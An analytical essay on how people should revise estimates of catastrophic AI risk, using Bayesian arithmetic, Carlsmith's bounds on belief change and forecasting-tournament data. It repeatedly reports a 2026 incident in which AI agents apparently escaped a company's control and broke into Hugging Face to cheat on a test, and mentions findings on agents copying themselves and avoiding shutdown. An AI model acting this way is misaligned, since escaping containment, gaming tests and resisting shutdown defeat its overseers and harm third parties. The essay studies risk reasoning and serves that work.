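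But Soares thinks another kind of competence could save people. He says that if humanity were especially competent and lucky, it might heed the warning signs and stop in time. The conditional risks in the bottom row are close together only if "competent" companies are good at engineering but keep going despite those signs. The estimate should be much lower than 90% for a company that could recognise an impossible task, abandon it, and help persuade its rivals to do the same.

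Competence matters most in cases between these extremes. For example, under a plan on Anthropic's alignment blog, the company would audit a model several times during training, using many methods. If it found signs of misalignment, it would quickly look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If it kept failing in the same way, it would change its plans and explain why alignment seemed intractable. This could work well if mistakes are visible and fixable, but every step requires someone to notice a problem and respond properly, which OpenAI failed to do after its outage in July 2026.

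Competent staff also need enough time. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in a few months, and he isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. If companies are racing, the risk could therefore be well above 5% even if they are careful and competent. Someone who believes this should start with a higher estimate but raise it less when a company turns out to be incompetent.

### Robins's 17.42%

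Liam Robins, whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year, is one of the few people to have published enough of his reasoning for others to trace the effect of each change. He starts with eleven possible reasons to reject the case for AI doom, including that AGI won't arrive by 2040, that AI won't try to take over, and that researchers can align a superintelligence. He gives most of them a probability and combines the probabilities in a flowchart.

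Only three of the probabilities changed between the two estimates. He lowered the chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040 from 15% to 5%, and the chance that intelligence makes an AI morally good from 30% to 15%. The warning-shot revision raised the chance that people would identify and stop a dangerous AI from 20% to 30%, so he became more optimistic about the only claim that directly concerned how well people would handle such an AI. Together, the three changes raised his inside-view estimate from 37.5% to 42.22%.

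The companies also entered his estimate in another way. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) multiplied his inside view by three discounts: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. He justified the 0.6 with the self-interest assumption. These people were "not suicidal", he wrote, and Sam Altman would "pull the plug" if he truly believed that AI would kill him and his child. (The figure in the title is lower than 3.38% because Robins at first gave a 50% chance that AI won't try to take over, and later used 25%.)

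The following table starts from the old estimate and makes his changes one at a time.

| Change | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4% |
| New probabilities for the claims | 3.8% |
| No discount for developers' and officials' apparent confidence | 6.3% |
| No discount for failed predictions of doom | 8.4% |
| Superforecasters' estimate averaged in with a weight of 80%, instead of a discount of 0.2 | 9.1% |
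| Superforecasters' weight reduced to 60% | 17.4% |

The new probabilities add only 0.4 points when applied first, and would add 1.9 if applied last. Dropping the discount based on self-interest adds 2.5 points. The largest change, about 8 points, comes from giving superforecasters less weight. Robins had some evidence for this, since the superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But that is evidence about forecasters, not about how AI companies behave. Citing his 17.42% to show how much the companies' conduct had raised the risk would exaggerate the effect of that conduct several times over.

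Robins's old method also had a technical fault. He called his discounts "Bayes factors" but multiplied the probability by them. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, so it should multiply the odds. Applying the same three discounts to the odds would have reduced 37.5% to about 5% instead of 3.38%.

He had also used developers' self-interest twice. He gave them a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous AI partly because they had no "death wish" and would put their best engineers to work once they detected a threat, and he then used their wish to survive to justify the 0.6. In 2026 he removed the 0.6, but he doesn't say how much of the 20% had also depended on self-interest. If some of it did, he should have lowered the 20% before raising it for the warning shots. In 2025, a reader who described himself as a government official had told him to ignore officials' apparent confidence entirely, because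 they knew far less about new risks than he supposed.

### Kokotajlo's plans

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI because he had stopped trusting it, yet in July 2026 he became more optimistic about human survival. The reason was the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". He now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that had released a long scenario about how to manage superintelligence earlier that month. It divides what the world might do into five plans, which Astral Codex Ten describes roughly as follows:

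- **Plan D:** nobody takes any particular action, and the companies keep racing.
- **Plan C:** one company or country takes the danger seriously, builds a lead of one to six months and spends it on safety research.
- **Plan B:** one country sabotages its rival's AI projects to gain time.
- **Plan A:** the leading countries agree to slow down, check that the others are complying and use the extra time to solve alignment.
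- **Plan S:** the leading countries agree to stop making AI more capable, perhaps indefinitely.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to a summary by Timewell, the authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15% chance when the report was released and considered Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50%. By the end of July, 80,000 Hours reported a 5 to 20% chance for Plan A "or something like it", which may be a slightly broader category. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

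The overall chance of survival is the sum, over all the plans, of each plan's probability times the chance of survival under it. The running example uses the same method, but here the hypotheses are about what the world will do. Kokotajlo thought the letter made the better plans more likely. Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, calculated that this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points, and he agreed with the revision.

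Kokotajlo's other figures make a gain of this size plausible. He gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. If the risk under Plan D is 60%, for example, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 4.5 points. A gain of 1 to 9 points would then require moving about 2 to 20 points of probability.

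The letter is weak evidence about the companies' character, but it may have changed what they and the government will do next. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argues that its main purpose was to let everyone know that the others might also be willing to stop. Companies that would slow down if the others did can act on that willingness only once they know the others share it. Soares called the letter too little, too late.

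Company competence also matters more under some plans than others. Plan C depends heavily on one company making good use of a few months. Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models, so outsiders could catch their mistakes, and would let the pause continue until alignment was solved. But the case for Plan A's safety rests mainly on keeping highly capable AIs inside guarded data centres, with AIs from other companies and countries watching them. OpenAI had just failed at containment, so the attack on Hugging Face is also a reason to lower the estimated chance of survival under Plan A, unless other people do the guarding.

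### Who builds it, and how seriously they take it

One participant in an earlier forum discussion put the risk of "massively catastrophic" misalignment below 20% if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which seemed relatively cautious, developed AGI first and somehow prevented anyone else from following. If a less cautious developer overtook them, or they couldn't stop many others from building AGI too, the participant put the risk above 50% and perhaps as high as 75 to 90%.

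Someone with this view who now thinks less of the three companies should raise the 20%, but the effect on the total may be modest. Suppose they give a 30% chance to one of the three leading and keeping everyone else out, and put the risk at 75% otherwise. Raising the 20% to 35% then takes the total from 58.5% to 63%, because most of their estimate came from developers they never trusted.

Another participant asked how these companies, given their poor record on alignment, would find a reliable method. The first participant replied that researchers close to AGI may see solutions that nobody can see earlier, and that the companies employed many smart and creative people. This defence again relies on the companies' competence, so the events of 2026 weaken it.

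Another forum writer argues that AI development looks much more like a failing effort to solve a hard problem, such as the response to COVID, than a competent one, such as the Apollo programme. Apollo engineers worked out minute details, ran simulation after simulation and planned for remote possibilities. In AI, investment in capabilities is over a hundred times investment in safety. Companies drop safety commitments when they become hard to keep, and most plan to have AI solve alignment for them. By comparison, cryptographers usually spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. The writer can't see how anyone who accepts all this could put the risk of extinction below 25%, but could imagine a lower figure if companies took the problem seriously enough.

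The argument gives a good reason to doubt that the companies are careful and competent, but it doesn't establish the 25% estimate, which also depends on how hard alignment is. Someone who sees a 60% chance that alignment is easy, with a 2% risk, and a 40% chance that it is hard, with a 50% risk, can accept every criticism of the companies and still arrive at 21%. A different forum writer argues that success is possible without an Apollo-like effort. In this writer's view, starting a company requires several things that won't happen by default, but avoiding an AI takeover may not, so there is a meaningful chance of surviving even if the field of AI safety hardly grows.

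People who accepted the Apollo argument before the summer of 2026 already had little confidence in the companies, so the accident could not lower it much. If they had given the three hypotheses in the running example probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, the accident would have raised their estimate from 26.8% to 28.4%.

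## Whether the behaviour should have been expected

People who accepted the Apollo argument barely raised their estimates after the accident, partly because they already thought such an accident was fairly likely. Their probabilities for the three hypotheses imply a 43.5% chance of one, compared with 23.5% for the person in the running example. So when someone says an accident has made them much more worried, it helps to ask how likely they had thought it was and what they would have concluded if it hadn't happened.

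### What a quiet summer would have shown

The person in the running example gave the accident a 23.5% chance, so they gave a summer without one a 76.5% chance. They can work out their estimate after a quiet summer as before, multiplying each prior by the probability of *no* accident under that hypothesis (90%, 60% and 50%).

| | Chance | Careful and competent | Willing but not competent | Not careful | Overall estimate |
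|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 23.5% | 26% | 43% | 32% | 21% |
| No accident | 76.5% | 71% | 20% | 10% | 11% |

If the person weights the two possible estimates by their chances, the average is the estimate they started with:

0.235 × 20.96% + 0.765 × 10.88% = 13.25%.

This is conservation of expected evidence, and it holds for any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

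The equation expresses little more than the fact that H must be true either with E or without it, but it restricts how people may react to news. According to *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a high probability of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low probability of strong evidence in the other. Here the quiet summer was about 3.3 times as likely as the accident, so the accident raises the estimate by 7.7 points, while a quiet summer would have lowered it by only 2.4.

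How much someone can raise their estimate after the accident depends on how much they would have lowered it after a quiet summer. Someone who would have stayed at 13% after a quiet summer, on the grounds that one summer proves nothing, also has to stay at 13% after the accident. Someone who would have gone down by 1 point can go up by only 3.3 points.

They might reply that companies can keep accidents secret, so a quiet summer only means that outsiders heard of none. That is fair, but secrecy makes both revisions smaller. With the disclosure rates used earlier (90%, 70% and 30%), hearing of no accident lowers the estimate from 13.25% to 12.6%, and hearing of one raises it to only 16.8%.

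Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described an extreme form of this mistake in 1631. Courts took it as proof of guilt if an accused woman had led a bad life, but also if she had led a good one, because witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. A critic of AI companies makes the same mistake if they treat a company's disclosure of an accident as proof of recklessness but would have treated silence as proof of a cover-up. If disclosing the accident counts against the company beyond the accident itself, then staying silent about it would have to count in the company's favour.

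### Predictable directions

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI risk. He had noticed that people became more worried each time a company released an impressive new model, and so did he, even though he had expected the models to improve quickly. He wanted to know whether this could be rational.

Carlsmith shows that a rational person can sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move, though some people think this is impossible. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. They can't raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. Their current confidence only has to equal the average of what it might become, weighted by probability. The person in the running example could likewise predict, with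 76.5% confidence, that they would be slightly less worried by the end of the summer.

Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". They put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

They have an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32.

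The mistake he worries about is to guess the 50% too low because the model is still far away. A person might say that the risk would be 20% with a scary GPT-6, which makes their overall estimate 18%, and then find when the model arrives that they believe 50%. Someone could in principle make money from this inconsistency. Before the release, the person would agree to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to take place only if GPT-6 turns out scary, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then. When the time comes, they think it is worth $50 and still have to sell it for $30. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

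The running example contains the same kind of inconsistency. The person estimated the risk at 10% before working out what their opinion of the companies implied. An accident had a 23.5% chance and would raise their estimate to 21%. For the 10% to be consistent with this, their estimate would have to fall to 6.6% after a summer without an accident, but their own conditional risks give 10.9%.

The rule applies only to future beliefs that a person expects to be more accurate than their present ones. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they board, but this is no reason to think it more likely now. Carlsmith considered whether his future fear of AI might be similar. He decided to trust that fear more than his present calm because his future self would have seen the systems in question. He says he would also trust his future self if he turned out to be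 *less* afraid.

### How likely an estimate is to double

Carlsmith also gives a limit on how much more worried a person can expect to become. The chance that their probability estimate will ever grow to *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*. If someone's estimate is 1%, they should think it at most 50% likely that it will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%.

Suppose someone who puts the risk at 1% gave a 20% chance to one day putting it at 10%. That possibility alone would contribute 0.2 × 10% = 2% to their average future estimate, which is already twice their present one. Probabilities can't be negative, so the other cases couldn't bring the average back down to 1%.

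The limit is especially strict for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with this estimate should think they have at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever raising it to 1%. That would be hard to reconcile with believing that AI has an even chance of becoming much more capable and suspecting that this would be at least slightly alarming. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all.) The same arithmetic applies to extreme pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think they have at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

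Carlsmith found that he had made this error himself. In a 2021 report, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the kind of advanced AI that could cause one by then at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if they did. He was therefore predicting that if he saw machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% confident that everyone would survive. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate, though under the 1/*x* rule the chance of ever doing so should have been less than 50%.

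But a large revision doesn't prove irrationality. Up to half of the people who start at 5% could rationally reach 10% at some point, and Carlsmith allows that he might have received enough alarming evidence to justify the change. He thinks it more likely that the 5% was wrong, and that a person who discovers this should say so and move to the better number at once. Someone who held back to look consistent would keep the original mistake.

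He also warns against applying the limit to numbers that people make up on the spot. Someone pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a second later one in 10⁴⁰. They never had a precise belief to revise, so the limit doesn't imply that they should have considered this ten-billion-fold change nearly impossible. Many p(doom) figures are somewhere between such guesses and considered estimates, so the limit is a better test of someone who has published their reasoning. For example, Robins's estimate rose about fivefold in a year. If he had been reasoning consistently, the chance of his estimate ever rising that far would have been at most 19%. Most of the rise came from changes of method, which he acknowledged.

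### The river and the waterfall

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, since evidence tends to point towards the truth. Carlsmith describes one exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 80% × 10% = 8%.

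There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign after a mile, in which case their estimate will rise to 10%. They can predict this rise even though they also predict that they will probably survive. If they survive the waterfall, the estimate will fall to zero.

AI risk could work in the same way. Someone might think that advanced AI will probably arrive, that it would carry a small risk, and that nobody will know how small until it does. Each year that AI keeps improving makes it less likely that advanced AI never arrives, which would be the safe outcome, so this person should expect their worry to rise before it falls.

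This justifies only a small increase. The boater goes from 8% to 10%, and if they jump to 50% when they see no sign, something else must have changed their mind. The increase also depends on the boater getting no early information about the waterfall's size. AI companies' behaviour is that kind of information, because it bears on how dangerous advanced AI would be if it came. A person can reasonably expect to become a little more worried as AI becomes more capable, but the waterfall example gives them no reason to expect that the companies' behaviour will keep disappointing them.

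### Whether informed people should have been surprised

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Altman had read all the literature on AI risk, and that the attack should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation". Alexander would have trusted Altman more if it had not surprised him, and found it hard to understand how anyone who knew the subject could have changed their view because of it.

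Alexander had made the general argument two and a half years earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*. He imagines someone evenly divided between a theory that laboratory leaks have a 33% chance of causing a pandemic in any decade and a theory that the chance is 10%, which gives an overall estimate of about 21%. Learning that a leak caused COVID would raise this estimate to 27.5%, while learning that it didn't would lower it to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too. He thinks Americans should likewise have treated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the kind of very large attack they should expect every fifty years or so.

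His figures are consistent with conservation of expected evidence, and the same reasoning supports part of what he says about Hugging Face. The next table shows how the running example changes if the person had thought the accident more likely under every hypothesis. The estimate before the summer is 13% in each row.

| Chance of the accident under the three hypotheses | Overall chance | After the accident | After a quiet summer |
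|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 23.5% | 21% | 11% |
| 50%, 80%, 90% | 63.5% | 16% | 8% |
| 85%, 95%, 98% | 89% | 14% | 8% |

The person in the bottom row was almost sure that there would be an accident, and rightly learns very little from it. Different figures would not change this much, because an event that someone thought 90% likely can raise their estimate by at most a ninth. But that person must also have been ready to cut their estimate by almost half if the summer had been quiet. Someone who now says that the attack was obvious, but who would not have lowered their estimate if it hadn't happened, doesn't fit any of these rows.

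The person in the middle row also expected an accident, since they thought it more likely than not, but they still learn something when it happens. They would learn nothing from an expected event only if they had been certain of it. So Alexander's argument depends on how close to certain informed people should have been that an attack of this kind would happen by July 2026.

People had good reasons to expect an incident like this eventually, and Toner called it an "open secret" that developers expected one. The timing was harder to predict, and Cowen and Gans said it came sooner than they expected. It was also easier to predict what models could do than what they would do. Barry was not surprised that models could carry out the attack, which exploited at least three previously unknown security flaws. But Barry treats it as a separate matter that they did something that would be a serious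 crime merely to cheat on a test. Alexander thinks it was "just barely" plausible beforehand that AI would not do such things, so by his own figures he had little to learn from the attack, while someone who found the same literature only fairly convincing had more to learn.

Alexander's comparisons also come from areas with longer records. He points out that there have been over a hundred mass shootings, so another one adds almost nothing to what people know about who commits them. There was no comparable record of break-ins by AI agents from which to calculate a normal rate.

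Alexander accepts that some people should revise a lot after a single event, for instance if they had thought it extremely unlikely or if it exposes a flaw in how they understood the world. A reader at Astral Codex Ten thought this applied to a great many people, since most have no theory of how often laboratories leak, or have one that amounts to "scientists are smart people and wouldn't be that dumb". A proven leak would rightly shock them. The self-interest assumption is a similar theory about AI companies, and people who relied on it were right to be shocked by the attack on Hugging Face. Alexander's complaint is better aimed at people who had already rejected that assumption and were shocked anyway.

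*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* may describe such a case. It recounts finding the arguments for catastrophe intellectually convincing in 2022 but remaining sceptical deep down until the attack. If the stated estimate of 5 to 15% already allowed for such incidents, the attack gave little reason to raise it. If the estimate instead reflected the scepticism, it was too low for someone who accepted the arguments.

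### Expecting an accident and expecting negligence

Alexander was writing about what the AI did. Someone can be certain that AI agents will eventually escape without having a view on whether the company running them will notice.

Suppose the person in the running example had been certain that an AI company would lose control of its agents that summer. The loss of control itself then does not change their estimate. But they still gave a careful and competent company a 25% chance of noticing late, compared with 80% for the other two kinds, so learning that the company did notice late raises their estimate from 13% to 19%. That is most of the increase to 21% that would have followed if the whole accident had been news to them. If the company had caught its agents promptly, the estimate would have fallen to 8%, even though the agents had escaped.

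Many of the complaints about OpenAI were of this second kind. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* calls for mandatory logging of all untested models, so that a company can catch an incident immediately instead of days or weeks later. Someone who had predicted the escape could reasonably be surprised that such a basic precaution was missing.

They could also have predicted the negligence. Someone who thought that most AI companies would fail to notice an escape had little to learn from either the escape or the negligence, and people who accepted the Apollo argument came close to this view. But people who say "I expected this" often don't make clear which of the two they predicted, and someone who predicted only the escape should still revise their opinion of the companies.

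Later incidents will provide less new information about AI, but possibly more about AI companies. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it expects attacks by AI agents to become more common as more models become good at hacking. If so, another escape will surprise few people. But a careful company that expects escapes will watch for them, so a company that notices the next one late will have a weaker excuse than OpenAI had in July.

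Even when informed people learn nothing new from an event, it can change what they expect others to do. Alexander's example is Harvey Weinstein, whose abuse Hollywood insiders already knew about. The public allegations showed everyone who wanted to act that others would support them. This may be why Alexander could dismiss the attack as old news and, within days, raise his estimate of humanity's chance of survival because of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The two reactions are consistent if he had expected the attack but not the letter.

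### Comparing movement with uncertainty

So far, judging whether a revision was reasonable has required knowing what the person would have thought in other circumstances. People seldom record this. Two economists have devised a test that uses only the sequence of probabilities a person reported. In Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, it rests on two quantities:

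- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in a belief. A change from 20% to 30% adds 0.1² = 0.01.
- **Uncertainty** is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current belief. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%.

If someone follows Bayes' rule from a sound prior, the average movement in their beliefs must equal the average fall in their uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. Someone who keeps making large changes to their beliefs without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before.

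Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the tosses, the probability that both coins will land heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to zero, and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

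The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief changes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). Conservation of expected evidence requires the average of *q* to be *p*, so the average of this expression is zero.

Now take someone who reports existential risk estimates of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in four successive years. The movement is

0.05² + 0.07² + 0.08² = 0.0138.

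Uncertainty has risen by 0.12, from 0.09 to 0.21, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.0138 + 0.12 = 0.1338. This excess is very weak evidence of inconsistency, even though the average for a consistent person is zero.

One reason is that the rule concerns an average over all possible histories, and a single history can differ from that average by chance. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of making one in each of the three remaining weeks, his chance of winning is 12.5% at first, 25% if he survives the first week and 50% if he survives the second. An observer who reports these figures is reasoning perfectly. Yet if the politician survives both weeks, which happens one time in four, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.219, considerably more than in the sequence of risk estimates.

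The rise from 10% to 30% could likewise involve no mistake. By Carlsmith's rule, up to a third of people who start at 10% and update consistently could reach 30% at some point. Three independent pieces of news would be enough to raise the estimate that far if each were about 1.6 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

There is also far too little data. The economists recommend their main statistical test only when the total movement in a set of beliefs is at least 3, and it would take about 217 sequences like this one to reach that total. Collecting them from 217 people who worry about AI wouldn't solve the problem, because these people have read about the same incidents, so their revisions are not independent.

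Finally, the test is poor at detecting a steady drift in one direction, which is the error we would most suspect here. It measures whether beliefs tend to move back towards 50%. The sequence fails the test because the person started well below 50% and moved up towards it. If someone had started at 70% and moved up to 90% in steps of similar size, the test would have found too little movement.

It is better at detecting people whose estimates go back and forth. Carlsmith says that his own level of concern varies from day to day. Some variation is harmless, but a consistent person whose estimate is 20% can expect at most a two-thirds chance of it reaching 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of it returning to 20%. The probability of ten such round trips is under 0.5%. Someone who expects to alternate between the two figures all year should settle on a number in between.

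Better data do show excess movement in people's beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. But in a large betting market on sports events, movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the economists had removed rapid price changes that looked like noise. The economists could follow each belief until it reached 0% or 100% because these events had known outcomes, but nobody will be able to do this for an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

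### Repeated surprise

A run of surprises in the same direction is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it seems. In July 2026 Zvi wrote of the attack on Hugging Face that "every time we learn more details, it somehow makes things seem worse." If each new batch of details had been equally likely to make things look better or worse, the chance of five bad batches in a row would have been about 3%. But if each batch had a 75% chance of making things look slightly worse and a 25% chance of making them look much better, the chance would have been about 24%. The batches also described a single event, so they probably shared an explanation.

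Becoming less surprised by each new accident is a more useful sign that someone has lowered their opinion of the companies. In the running example, the person gives the first accident a 23.5% chance. After it happens, they trust the companies less and give a second, independent accident a 36% chance. After the second, they give a third a 42% chance. If the third accident surprises them as much as the first did, they have not really lowered their opinion, whatever number they report.

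People who keep raising their estimates of risk after each accident may be revising too little each time, so that they learn from each new accident part of what they should have learned from the last. They may be relying on a source that passes on mostly bad news. Or they may be taking first accounts too literally. These often come from the company responsible, which has an interest in making the accident sound manageable. Readers who know this can allow for worse details when they see the first statement, and will then have less reason to revise when those details come out.

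Someone who expects the next report to raise their estimate by 3 points *on average* should add those 3 points now, but no more. Carlsmith warns against adding too much, as when a person sees their confidence that a candidate will win rise to 95%, decides that it is obviously heading for 100%, and raises it to 100% immediately. The remaining 5% is the chance that the trend will reverse.

The same check applies to pessimists. Someone who thought that AI companies would never sacrifice anything for safety should have been surprised when OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. If another pause after another accident would surprise them just as much, they have learned too little from the first pause.

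## Why people revise too little or too much

Since the 1960s, psychologists have used problems with a known right answer to study how people revise their beliefs. In the classic design, an experimenter picks one of two bags of poker chips at random, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and draws chips from it. People then state how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag. In three experiments of this kind, reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that people usually moved their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires, an error called conservatism.

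For example, suppose that 70% of the chips in one bag are red and 70% of those in the other are blue. Drawing a red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the mostly blue one. If the experimenter draws eight red chips and four blue ones, putting each back before drawing the next, the blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The probability of the mostly red bag is therefore 97%, and someone who answers 75% is being conservative.

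In experiments by Phillips and Edwards, people saw chips drawn from a bag and estimated the probability that it was one kind of bag or another. They revised their estimates less than Bayes's theorem prescribes. The shortfall was the same whatever the prior probability and however many chips they saw, but it was smaller when each chip was weaker evidence. People learned more when they were paid according to their answers.

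Later researchers rarely tried very weak evidence. A survey of 21 papers covered more than 500 experimental conditions, and in all of them the signal pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested weaker evidence in an online experiment with 500 people. A computer chose a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and drew one card from it. For example, when diamonds made up 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple deck, drawing a diamond made the green deck 55% likely. The experimenters used sixteen strengths of evidence, for which the correct probability ranged from just over 50% to about 95%.

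When the right answer was above two-thirds, people moved too little, as in the older experiments. When it was below 60%, they moved too much, and they treated the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were. The switch came at about 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people behaved on average as if it were

0.88 × *S*^0.76.

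Augenblick and colleagues propose that people revise too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence because they have only a vague sense of how strong evidence is, so they treat all of it as closer to medium strength. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions, as did people with more practice at the task.

### One accident and many news items

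In the running example, the accident is 4.4 times as likely if the companies are not careful and competent as if they are. This is strong evidence by the standard of the card experiment, so we would expect people to react to it too weakly. The next table applies the formula to the accident and to a minor news item with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, such as a former employee's complaint about a company's culture. Both calculations start from the usual 60% probability that the companies are careful and competent.

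| Evidence | Correct likelihood ratio | Ratio people would act on | Correct probability of "careful and competent" | Probability people would reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accident | 4.4 | 3.3 | 26% | 31% |
| One minor news item | 1.1 | 1.16 | 58% | 56% |
| Ten independent minor items | 2.6 | 4.4 | 37% | 26% |

The error on a single minor item is too small to notice, but ten such items move this person's estimate further than the accident does, even though together they are much weaker evidence. If some items were good news and others bad, the errors would partly cancel. The estimate would swing too much, but it wouldn't end up far from where it should be.

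When Augenblick and colleagues showed people three cards at once, people paid too little attention to the number of cards. Extrapolating from card games to news, ten items in a single article might have less effect than ten spread over a month. In the card experiments, 96% of people correctly ignored a card when the two decks were identical and the card was therefore uninformative. But news readers can't check how informative an article is in the same way, and may not realise that today's article repeats last week's.

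Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds when more is at stake. Augenblick and colleagues analysed over 5 million transactions on a sports betting market and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, and too little just before it. Since an existential catastrophe may be decades away or never happen, people who follow AI news closely probably overreact to most of it.

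People may also choose the wrong things to read. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards that gave evidence, participants bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. Someone who reads commentary on AI companies every day but never opens the 91-page independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack is making a similar choice.

### Long debates that changed little

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether people would revise their estimates of existential risk after hearing from those who disagreed. The 169 superforecasters and subject experts had incentives to persuade one another and four months for discussion. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that they exchanged millions of words. Neither side materially changed the other's estimates, so the two medians for extinction from AI ended far apart, at 0.38% and 3%.

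In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

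In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and an adversarial collaboration, a more intensive format in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly by video call.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
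| Median risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Median year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

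("Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, so a loss of control that left most people alive and prosperous would not count.)

The two groups understood each other well enough to summarise each other's arguments, and they agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents.

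The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Karger explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it came. METR's 2026 finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is weaker, but sceptics who stand by what they said should probably have raised their estimate part of the way to 1%.

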